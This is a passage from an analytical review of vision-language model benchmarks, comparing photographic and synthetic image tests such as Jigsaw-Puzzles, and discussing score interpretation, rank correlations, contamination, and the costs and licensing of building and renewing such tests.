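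Published scores should state whether the model could run code. The human participants in Jigsaw-Puzzles had no tools, and Lyu and colleagues say the models were tested under the same conditions. If a newer model scored 95% with a Python interpreter, its lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro's 77.14% could come entirely from the interpreter.

A test builder can trim the pieces to discourage edge matching. Wu and colleagues did this in a video version of their puzzles, where the model puts six shuffled clips in order. They removed 5% of the frames from both ends of each clip, so the last frame of one clip would no longer nearly match the first frame of the next. Trimming a strip from every side of each piece would do the same for a photo jigsaw. But it would also remove evidence that people use, and it might leave some puzzles with several right answers instead of one.

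People match edges when they solve real jigsaws, so whether it counts as cheating for a model depends on what the score is meant to show. A high score is good evidence that a model can reassemble a cut-up photograph, whatever method it used. Concluding that the model understands how the scene fits together also requires showing that it couldn't have gotten the same score from the edges, the answer options or the shapes of the pieces.

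## Are photographs a harder test than synthetic scenes, and do the two agree?

Lyu and colleagues built Jigsaw-Puzzles from photographs partly because they consider photographs more visually complex than the images in four earlier tests of spatial reasoning. They may well be right, but they didn't measure complexity, and a complex picture doesn't always make a hard question. Six studies directly compare models on real and synthetic images or videos. Models did worse on the real ones in two studies and on the synthetic ones in four. In all six, the two sets also differ in other ways, so none shows that photographs are harder or easier in themselves.

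### Five columns of ticks and crosses

The four earlier tests all date from 2025. As Lyu and colleagues describe them, LEGO-Puzzles has 1,100 questions of 11 types, some of which take several steps. VGRP-Bench has 20 kinds of grid puzzle. Mind the Gap covers spatial relations, navigation and mental rotation, and CAPTURe asks models to count objects when something blocks the view of some of them. Lyu and colleagues compare the tests in a table:

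| Test | Understanding | Reasoning | High visual complexity | Great scalability | Automated construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURe | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Mind the Gap | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| VGRP-Bench | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| LEGO-Puzzles | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Jigsaw-Puzzles | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Visual complexity is the only column in which Jigsaw-Puzzles alone has a tick, and the only one that separates it from LEGO-Puzzles.

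Lyu and colleagues put crosses in that column for two different reasons. They object to LEGO-Puzzles, VGRP-Bench and Mind the Gap because their images are synthetic, but to CAPTURe because its scenes are simple. The objection to CAPTURe is about what the pictures show, so it would apply equally to a photograph of a single cup on a table. As evidence, they print one example question each from Mind the Gap and LEGO-Puzzles, but they give no figures for any of the five tests.

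One possible measure is the number of objects in the image. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a test in which a model sees two scenes and must name every object that appears in both. The main set has three to seven objects per scene, and the best models scored 35%. In a harder, entirely synthetic set with 8 to 16 objects, every model tested scored below 1%. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which gives no credit unless the whole list is right. A model that judged each object correctly 80% of the time would get all five objects right 33% of the time, but all twelve only 7%. Counting objects also requires deciding what an object is, since a full bookshelf could count as one object or two hundred.

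Clutter is harder to define, but a program can estimate it from the share of the image made up of edges. It can also use the size of the compressed file, since a picture of a plain wall compresses to a smaller file than one of a bookshelf. Grain from a cheap camera would raise both figures without making the scene more complex.

People can judge complexity too. If enough people compare the pictures two at a time and say which is more complex, their choices will give a ranking of all the pictures.

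Applying these measures to a few hundred images from each test would take little work. Photographs would almost certainly score as more complex than grid puzzles. The comparison with LEGO-Puzzles is less certain, because a LEGO model made of many small bricks could have more edges than a photograph of a boat on a lake. The Jigsaw-Puzzles rule against very small elements probably also excluded some of the most complex photographs.

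Even if the photographs were clearly more complex, they wouldn't necessarily make harder questions. In a jigsaw, for example, detail along the cuts makes the pieces easier to match. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 97.18% on the hard version of Missing Piece Selection, which uses photographs, while models often score near chance on Mind the Gap, which doesn't use them.

### What a program knows about its own scene

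Synthetic scenes let a test maker change one thing at a time. Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025), in *BYO-Eval*, compare this to an eye test. Their program renders chess and poker scenes in Blender, varying the property they want to study and keeping everything else the same. To test counting under blur, for example, it renders one to four objects at five levels of blur, with ten images for each combination, or 200 in total. If a model makes more mistakes as the blur increases, the camera angle and the lighting can't be the reason.

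In another series, the number of chess pieces rose from 1 to 21. GPT-4.1 was always right up to five pieces, was off by about one on average up to 15, and made larger mistakes after that. Street photographs sorted by the number of cars wouldn't show the cause of mistakes as clearly, because a street with 15 cars usually also has smaller cars in the distance and more cars hidden behind others.

Synthetic scenes can also show arrangements that are rare in photographs. Arnould and colleagues put a single piece on a chessboard with four rows and four columns. Llama-4-Scout consistently named rows and columns that the board didn't have, probably because it defaulted to a normal board with eight of each. Few photographs show a 4×4 chessboard, so a test made from existing photographs would be unlikely to reveal this mistake.

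The results may apply only to the scenes in the test. Models that did well on chess scenes often did worse on poker scenes, where cards overlap and the layout is less regular. A test with only chessboards would have made them look better at counting than they are.

Simulators also provide answers that no annotator could work out by eye. *SYNCR* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that require comparing several videos. One task is to identify which object reached the highest speed across two videos of colliding objects. The answer comes from the simulator, which recorded every object's speed in every frame. To avoid near-ties, Ghazanfari and colleagues kept only questions in which the fastest object was ahead by a minimum margin.

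A simulator guarantees that the recorded answer is correct, but the answer may still not be visible to a person. Four people, answering by majority vote, scored 68% on the speed questions, 76% on questions about which object was nearest to another in 3D space, and 100% on three of the other six tasks. Some of the speed differences may have been too small to see, despite the minimum margin.

These human scores are rough. Ghazanfari and colleagues say that people and commercial models answered 100 questions per task, but all 40 resulting scores are multiples of 4%. This would always happen with 25 questions per task but would be extremely unlikely with 100. With 25 questions, a score of 68% has a margin of error of ±18 points.

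### Where real images were harder

Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, asked models how the odd one out in a picture differs from the rest. The synthetic part consists of 2,514 images, each a 7×7 grid of shapes in which one differs in color, orientation or size. The other part has 2,001 photographs of similar objects, one of which stands out. These are some of the F1 scores, which penalize both missing features and wrong ones:

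| Model | Photographs | Synthetic grids |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 48.2 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 47.6 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 41.6 | 88.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| Idefics2-8B | 19.5 | 64.3 |

All but one of the 18 models, LLaVA 1.6-7B, did worse on photographs than on grids, but the question about photographs was also harder. For a grid, the model picks one of three features, so a random guess is right a third of the time. For a photograph, it picks one or more of seven features, which makes 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possible answers. F1 gives partial credit, which reduces the difference in difficulty, but that difference could still account for a large part of the gap in scores.

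The answers for photographs are also more debatable. If one apple is red and slightly larger and off to the side, people may disagree about whether size and location belong in the answer. A fairer comparison would use only the 37% of photographs in which the odd object differs by color alone, and offer the same three options as the grids. If GPT-4o still scored 40 points lower on the photographs, the photographs themselves would probably be the reason.

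*4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a very different task. The models were given 100 real and 100 synthetic videos of events such as liquids flowing and objects breaking, and had to write code that rebuilt each one as a moving 3D scene. Scores for visual similarity were 0.88 lower on real videos, in standardized units where 1 is normally one standard deviation. Another model also answered questions about what happened in the rebuilt scenes, and those scores were 0.73 lower on real videos. Both differences held for most of the 18 models, so real footage is still harder for current models on this task.

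The real and synthetic videos show different events, so their content could explain some of the difference. The task also favors synthetic videos. Physics simulators produced them, and the models had similar simulation and graphics tools, so good code could reproduce a synthetic video almost exactly. Real cloth has creases, stains and loose threads that are very hard to write as code, even for a model that understands how the cloth falls.

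### Where synthetic images were harder

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Taxonomy*, used the same kinds of template question for 4,544 synthetic images and 1,258 photographs. Colored boxes mark several objects, and a question might ask which of them could serve as a temporary stepstool. Nine of the ten models scored higher on the photographs. The tenth, LLaVA-Next-Vicuna-7B, scored about 28% on both. The gap depends on the type of question:

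| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Pro, photographs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, synthetic | GPT-5, photographs | GPT-5, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object fits a description | 92.16% | 59.63% | 88.63% | 51.69% |
| Which object has a property, such as a material | 81.01% | 50.44% | 78.42% | 42.27% |
| Which object could serve a purpose | 63.40% | 52.93% | 59.18% | 45.78% |
| How two objects are placed | 73.32% | 66.72% | 74.58% | 66.09% |
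| All questions | 77.97% | 55.71% | 70.70% | 49.63% |

The gap is over 30 points for matching an object to a description or a property, but only 7 to 9 points for saying how two objects are placed. So the models seem to have more trouble identifying the synthetic objects than seeing where they are.

How Lee and colleagues found the objects may explain some of this. For the synthetic images, the game engine had a complete list of what was in the scene. For the photographs, other AI models had to detect the objects first, so the questions may cover only objects that are easy for AI to recognize. Gemini also wrote the descriptions of the objects, which may have helped its own score, but GPT-5 shows the same pattern.

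The test by Ross and colleagues, in which models name the objects that two scenes share, is a closer match. The task is the same for photographs and synthetic scenes, and both show three to seven objects per scene. Four people arranged objects on a blanket, a counter or the floor and photographed them with their phones. The synthetic scenes come from a game engine. Most models did better on the photographs. Ross and colleagues show the difference only in a bar chart, and it is small for the weakest models, whose scores were too low to differ much. PerceptionLM 3B, for example, scored 1% overall.

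These photographs are much simpler than a typical street scene, because the people who took them chose plain backgrounds and avoided hiding one object behind another. The synthetic scenes have stranger backgrounds, such as green marble, and odd proportions, such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control. A photographer could stage the same oddities, so the result may depend more on how unusual the scenes are than on whether they are synthetic.

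In *When Seeing Is not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 models played a guessing game. The model sees eight images and asks yes-or-no questions to identify the target. Three well-chosen questions are enough, since each can rule out half of the remaining images. The score runs from 0 to about 1 and rewards accuracy and speed. The models scored higher on photographs, averaging 0.43, than on AI-generated images, where they averaged 0.30 for places and faces and 0.41 for animals, traffic, vehicles and people at work.

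Liu and colleagues conclude that synthetic images are more challenging, but the similarity of the eight images in a game probably matters more. They report separate scores for each category, so a synthetic game apparently uses eight images from one category, such as kitchens or animals, while the photographs are a mixture. Eight kitchens are hard to tell apart with yes-or-no questions, whether the images are photographs or generated. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.59 on photographs and 0.30 on generated kitchens, but 0.63 on generated animals. If generated images were themselves the problem, the animals should also have been harder than the photographs. A game with eight photographs of kitchens would test this.

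For the remaining study, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026), 12 Montreal residents described 50 photographs and 50 photorealistic synthetic images of streets by answering questions on 30 topics, from visible features to overall impression. All seven models' answers matched the residents' more often on the photographs. However, the two sets showed different streets, and only one to three residents annotated each image. The residents may also have found the synthetic streets harder to judge, which would lower the models' agreement with them even if the models perceived both kinds of image equally well.

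### Familiarity from training

Photographs may be easier because vision-language models learn from huge numbers of them on the web, where kettles stand on stoves and ducks are smaller than sofas. A model that can't quite make out a gray shape on a stove can guess "kettle" and will usually be right. The same guess is much less reliable in a synthetic scene with objects in random places. Ross and colleagues suggest this kind of unfamiliarity as one reason their synthetic images were harder. It would also explain why identifying objects was the main difficulty in the synthetic scenes of Lee and colleagues.

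The mistake on the small chessboard probably has the same cause. Llama-4-Scout had presumably seen thousands of normal boards, and that experience led to wrong answers when the board was unusual. Familiarity therefore helps on ordinary photographs but can hide weaknesses that matter in unusual situations.

A model may also have seen a test's photographs during training. Ross and colleagues took new photographs to avoid this. The photographs in Jigsaw-Puzzles come from the public CC3M collection, so a model that had seen one of them whole might remember something of what belongs in the top left corner. With so many training images, that memory is probably faint, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's 30.00% on Order Generation suggests that it didn't help much. A test maker could check by running the same tasks on photographs taken after the model's training ended.

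### Do the two kinds of test rank models the same way?

Even if one kind of image is harder, both could put models in the same order. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models without ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if both rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the results of Lee and colleagues, the same four models lead on photographs and on synthetic images, in the same order. Of the other six models, four differ by two places and two differ by one. The squared differences add up to 4 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 18, so

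$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.89$$

In Dahou and colleagues' results, F1 scores on photographs and on grids have a lower correlation, 0.72 across 18 models. The same five models lead on both, but Idefics2-8B is seventh on grids and second to last on photographs.

Ghazanfari and colleagues made this comparison for video. They tested 17 open models on their synthetic questions and on two tasks from MVU-Eval, a test that uses real videos. The rank correlation between the synthetic questions and the real-video tasks was 0.86 for the task about the order of events and 0.92 for the task about comparing videos. Larger models tend to do better on everything, which could produce a high correlation by itself. After adjusting for model size, the correlations were still 0.78 and 0.87.

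Much of this agreement arises because both kinds of test separate strong models from weak ones. Among the eight models with the best synthetic scores, the correlations fall to 0.37 and 0.48, though these figures are imprecise with so few models. InternVL3.5-38B, for example, is second on the synthetic questions but seventh of the eight on both real tasks. People choosing a model usually compare several strong ones, so the synthetic ranking would be a much weaker guide for them than one would expect from a correlation of 0.92.

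A high correlation also doesn't show that two tests measure the same skill. Among children aged 5 to 15, a ranking by shoe size would look much like a ranking by spelling, because older children have bigger feet and spell better. Similarly, a model with better training data may improve at both counting cubes and reading street signs, even if the two skills have little in common. Adjusting for model size removes only one shared cause. Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability to understand video could explain their correlations.

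Comparing several skills at once would give better evidence. If synthetic counting questions measure counting, scores on them should predict which models count well in photographs better than they predict which models can tell left from right. If the scores predict both equally well, the questions probably measure general ability.

The closest match between real and synthetic images comes from Arnould and colleagues, who recreated 80 of their rendered chess scenes, ten for each number of pieces from one to eight, and photographed them. For six of eight models, they report correlations above 0.99 between the results on photographs and on synthetic images. For Gemma3-12B, the correlation was only 0.64 or 0.75, depending on the type used.

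These correlations are not about rankings of models. Arnould and colleagues seem to have averaged each model's counts for one piece, two pieces and so on, and then compared the eight averages from photographs with the eight from synthetic images. Such a correlation can be perfect even if the model fails on one kind of image. Suppose a model counts every synthetic scene correctly but always sees two extra pieces in photographs:

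| Pieces on the board | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for synthetic image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Answer for photograph | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The correlation between the two rows of answers is exactly 1, but the model's accuracy is 100% on synthetic images and 0% on photographs. A correlation above 0.99 therefore shows only that the model's answers on photographs rise as its answers on synthetic images rise. Arnould and colleagues could show much more with the 80 pairs by reporting, for each pair, whether the model was right on both images, only one or neither.

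None of these studies cuts images into pieces, so they can't show whether synthetic jigsaws would be harder than photographic ones or rank models differently. A direct comparison would be easy to set up, because the same program can cut and shuffle both a photograph of a kitchen and a synthetic image of that kitchen.

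## What does it cost to build, enlarge and renew such a test?

Someone who builds a test pays some costs once and others again for every item. The program, the templates and any 3D models are fixed costs. The cost of another item, or of something the test has never shown before, depends on where the images come from:

| Type of test | Fixed costs | Cost of another item | Cost of new variety |
|---|---|---|---|
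| Altered photographs, as in Jigsaw-Puzzles | Cutting program, templates | Finding and screening a photograph | Little, because new photographs show new things |
| Labeled photographs, as in GQA | Question program, templates, cleaning up the labels | Almost nothing until the labels run out | New photographs and annotators to label them |
| Rendered scenes, as in CLEVR | Rendering program, templates, 3D models | Computing time | New 3D models, materials and layouts |
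| Hand-written questions | Guidelines, training the annotators | Writing and checking a question | Little, because people ask about whatever they notice |

A rendering program can make any number of test items. If a scene took five seconds to render, one computer could produce CLEVR's 100,000 images in about six days. But the scenes would contain only cubes, spheres and cylinders, however many the program rendered. To add a teapot, someone has to make or buy a 3D model of one, which the program can then use in every later scene.

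The CC3M dataset has 3.3 million photographs of a huge variety of things, and downloading them costs little. But many make bad puzzles, so people may have to look through them.

### Published prices

Li and colleagues don't report what JigShape cost or how many hours it took. Prices are easier to find for tests with paid annotators. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022) describes a test about where things are in a picture. Annotators earned £12 an hour and had 80 minutes to write 200 captions, which comes to 8p per caption. Checking was allowed 90 minutes for 500 captions, or 3.6p each.

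Harder questions cost much more. *MRMR* (2025) is a test of searching for text and images that requires expert knowledge. Annotators spent 10 minutes on each question and validators another 4, which comes to $1.63 per question at the base rate of $7 an hour.

Other tests rely on work done without extra pay. For *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in video, 12 graduate students and research staff worked about 804 hours in total. At £12 an hour, this work would have cost about £9,600.

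Volunteers also wrote the questions for *SpatiaLab*, a photograph test by Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026). These engineering graduates wrote about 1,500 questions, of which 1,400 remained after three rounds of review. The description of their recruitment doesn't include working hours. The images come from the web and the researchers' own photos, and contain 21 objects on average. Some questions are about things that no program could work out by cutting up a picture, such as whether a stack would fall if someone added another book. In the multiple-choice version, the best model scored 54.93% and people scored 87.57%.

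Suppose the two experts who chose the photographs for Jigsaw-Puzzles each spent ten seconds on each of the 10,000 candidates. Screening would then take about 56 hours and, at the same wage of £12 an hour, cost about £667. That is 61p for each of the 1,100 accepted photographs, or about 9p for each of the seven items made from a photograph.

This is slightly more than the 8p for a hand-written caption, and experts would probably charge more than £12 an hour. If people screen the photographs, automatic generation may therefore save little compared with simple hand-written items. It saves much more compared with questions that take 14 minutes each.

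### More items, but how much more information?

JigShape has 95,468 puzzles, but only 23,742 photographs, because each photograph is used at all four grid sizes. Most of the puzzles are training material:

| Purpose | Photographs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 22,992 | 91,968 |
| Evaluation | 250 | 1,000 |
| Held back for a future competition | 500 | 2,000 |
| Straight-cut comparison | No additional ones | 500 |

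The main published scores come from 250 photographs. The total number of puzzles is somewhat arbitrary, because the 16 pieces of a 4×4 puzzle can be numbered in about 20 trillion ways, and a program could produce billions more puzzles from the same photographs.

Such puzzles would add little information because items from the same photograph are correlated. If a model can't make sense of a dim photo of a harbor, it will probably fail on several puzzles made from that photo. Let $n$ be the number of photographs, $m$ the number of items per photograph and $\rho$ the correlation between the results on two items from the same photograph. The items are then worth as much as

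$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the 7,700 items in Jigsaw-Puzzles, a correlation of 0.2 would give 7,700 / 2.2 = 3,500. This counts only the precision of the overall score, which is the sampling error discussed earlier.

If a test has seven items from each of 1,100 photographs, increasing that to 70 items per photograph would raise the effective number of independent items from 3,500 to only about 5,200. Keeping seven items per photograph but using 11,000 photographs would make the test just as large and raise the effective number to 35,000. With a correlation of 0.2 between items from the same photograph, each photograph can never provide more information than 1/0.2, or five, independent items, however many are made from it.

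A margin of error should take these groups into account. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *SABRE* for a test in which some groups of four questions share a pair of images. They draw whole groups at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as in the original test, then recalculate the score. They repeat this 20,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

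Adding new photographs doesn't add new types of question. A version of Jigsaw-Puzzles with a million photographs would measure performance on the same five tasks more precisely, but it still wouldn't test other skills, such as counting chairs.

### When a model has already seen the photograph

Photographs from public collections such as COCO and CC3M may be in a model's training data. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained their jigsaw-solving model on COCO.

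Reshuffling the pieces guards against a model that has memorized the answer, but not against one that has memorized the photograph. Suppose the correct order for the quarters of a village square photo is [3, 1, 4, 2]. After a reshuffle, that order is probably wrong, but a model that has memorized the whole photo can still place the church tower at the top left, however the quarters are numbered. Rotation tests have the same weakness, because a model that has memorized the upright photograph can compare it with the rotated copy.

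Tests that use existing labels are less protected because their labels are also public. POPE could use a new set of questions about the same photographs, but the answers would still come from COCO's published annotations.

Keeping the answers secret doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the 500 photographs that Li and colleagues are holding back come from the same public collections as the rest. A model with web access might find the original photograph and compare the pieces with it.

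A model may score lower on photographs taken after its training because it remembered the old ones. Small differences in how the photographs were selected can also lower scores, as Recht and colleagues showed with ImageNet. A test maker should therefore give both sets to people as well. If the model's accuracy falls much more than people's, memory becomes a more likely explanation.

### Renewing the photographs

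In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a program that renews MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, with new images. For each type of question, a model summarizes what the old images have in common, then writes search queries for images uploaded to the web within the past year. Another part of the program collects recent uploads from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

A model checks the first ten results of each query. If fewer than seven fit the task, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in total. Other models then write a question, an answer and a list of steps for finding the answer. Tools such as an object detector and a text reader carry out those steps on the image. A language model that can't see the image then answers the question from the tools' output, and the program keeps the question only if this answer matches the original one.

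An update takes one to two hours, costs about $30 and yields about 5,900 questions, or half a cent each. Liu and colleagues estimate that producing this many by hand would cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. The wages above suggest a lower minimum, since 6,000 simple captions would cost about £700 to write and check once. At *MRMR*'s rate, 6,000 questions would cost $9,800, and both figures are far higher than the program's cost.

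People checked samples of the new questions and found that 96.06% of the answers were correct. A perfect model would therefore score about 96%. This limit hardly matters for the six models that Liu and colleagues tested, which scored between 74% and 83%, but it would matter for much stronger ones. Paying a person to check every answer, even at 3.6p each, would cost over £200, several times the price of the update.

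A dollar figure also becomes outdated when AI companies change their prices. *Beyond Spatial Benchmarks* (2026) therefore reports usage in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Checking 27,227 annotations with GPT-5.4 took about 54.5 million input tokens and 9 million output tokens, from which anyone can work out the cost at current prices.

The ranking of models may depend on which model is used to build the test. Qwen3-VL-8B came third in the main version of MMBench-Live, for which GPT-5 mini helped select the images, and first in a version for which Qwen models did that work. It may have benefited from images selected by a related model, but another Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from first place to third.

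Liu and colleagues also tested for leaked questions. They compared how confident Qwen2.5-VL-7B was in its answers to the original questions and to paraphrases of them, because a model that has memorized a question should be more confident about the original wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.0118 for MMBench and 0.0060 for MMBench-Live.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is older than the models that wrote the new questions, so it can't have memorized them. The 0.0060 difference on those questions must have another cause, such as awkward paraphrases, and the same cause could account for about half of the difference on MMBench. The smaller difference is therefore not evidence that renewal halved the effect of memorization.

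Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this method mainly detects memorized text and can't identify leaked images. They cite earlier research showing that leaked images can raise scores, but their own results don't show how much this affects tests made from photographs. Their limit on upload dates doesn't guarantee that the photographs are new, because people often upload old ones again.

MMBench-Live keeps the old question types so that scores remain comparable. Liu and colleagues note that this limits the addition of new tasks.

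### Generating the pictures

Lan and colleagues avoid searching for photographs by having AI models generate or edit the images. This also lets them show things that are rare in real life, such as a laboratory with a toaster in place of a microscope. In one case, the original image shows a busy warehouse with a roll of masking tape on a shelf, and the edited image shows a bagel in place of the tape. The model being tested has to say whether each image shows the tape and whether it shows the bagel, and gets credit only if all four answers are right.

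The finished test has 600 images and 1,000 questions. Six recent models averaged between 17.8% and 31.3% across its four parts.

The image generators sometimes leave out an object, draw the wrong number of objects or change something else in the scene. The recorded answer comes from the instructions, so it no longer matches the image. Lan and colleagues discard every item that Gemini 3.5 Flash answers correctly, which makes these errors more common among the items that remain.

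Suppose 10 of 100 images don't match their instructions, and the model correctly answers 80% of the questions about the other 90. The filter keeps the 18 good items that the model got wrong. It also keeps all 10 faulty items if the model's answers describe what is actually in the images. Ten of the 28 remaining items, or 36%, are then faulty, compared with 10% before filtering.

People therefore have to check every item that the filter keeps. They can correct the question or the answer, or draw a box around a flaw and have an image model repair only that area. The images may cost very little, but checking and correcting the items requires human reviewers, just as screening photographs does. A program that renders scenes from 3D models avoids most of this work.

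Lan and colleagues also edited 20 real photographs to test whether generated images were inherently harder. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 30% on the edited photographs and 26% on 100 generated images. With only 20 photographs, the margin of error is about ±20 points, so this comparison could easily miss a large difference.

### Should people write the questions?

Gavrikov, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *VisualOverload*, argue for new images and questions written by people, because reused images may already be in training data and automatic generation leads to "biases, trivial patterns, and low-quality queries". Six annotators wrote the test's 2,720 questions about 150 paintings of crowded scenes. One question is how many roses are lying on the floor. The main text does not give the hours or cost of this work. Gavrikov and colleagues also keep the answers private and score submissions on their own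 server.

The paintings have not been used in this kind of test before, but they are already online in museum collections on Google Arts & Culture, so models may well have seen them. The questions are better protected, since nobody can work out the private answers without studying the paintings in detail.

Questions written by people have patterns too. Gavrikov and colleagues gave three models the questions without the images and removed items with strong clues in the wording. The models still beat chance on questions about colors and counting, partly because small numbers are more common answers than large ones.

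*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that automatic generation can produce good questions. The paper's system searches for existing annotated datasets and turns them into new tests. It built 16 tests of 200 items each, and human reviewers, with help from an AI model, judged 98.2% of the items correct. For six of the tests, the researchers also gave models the datasets' original questions. The models scored 80% to 100% on these and 5.8 to 72.7 points lower on the new ones.

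These results address the complaint about low-quality questions fairly well, but not the one about reused images. GPT-6.1 Sol, which built the tests, averaged 95% on the seven that combine images and text, so a test that one model builds may leave little room to measure that model or a better one.

For tests that cut up photographs, the objection to reused images matters more than the objection to automatic questions. Every jigsaw question has the same wording, and the program already has the answer, so a human author would add little. Human authors are much more useful for questions about what a photograph shows, such as those in SpatiaLab.

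### Permission to use the images

Copyright can prevent test makers from using a photograph they find on the web. Gavrikov and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing paintings by artists who died more than 100 years ago, which puts the paintings in the public domain. Wasi and colleagues tried to avoid copyright problems when selecting images but warn that they may have missed some.

JigShape's photographs from Unsplash are free to use, while those from DIV2K and DIV8K are for academic research. A company testing a commercial product could leave out the DIV2K and DIV8K photographs and still have most of the collection.

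Some licenses let people share a photograph only in its original form, which probably rules out publishing it as a puzzle of shuffled pieces.

Renewing a test makes licensing a recurring cost. Every update of a test like MMBench-Live brings in photographs from new owners, and checking the rights to thousands of them could easily cost more than the $30 for making the questions. For rendered scenes, a builder has to check each 3D model's license only once.
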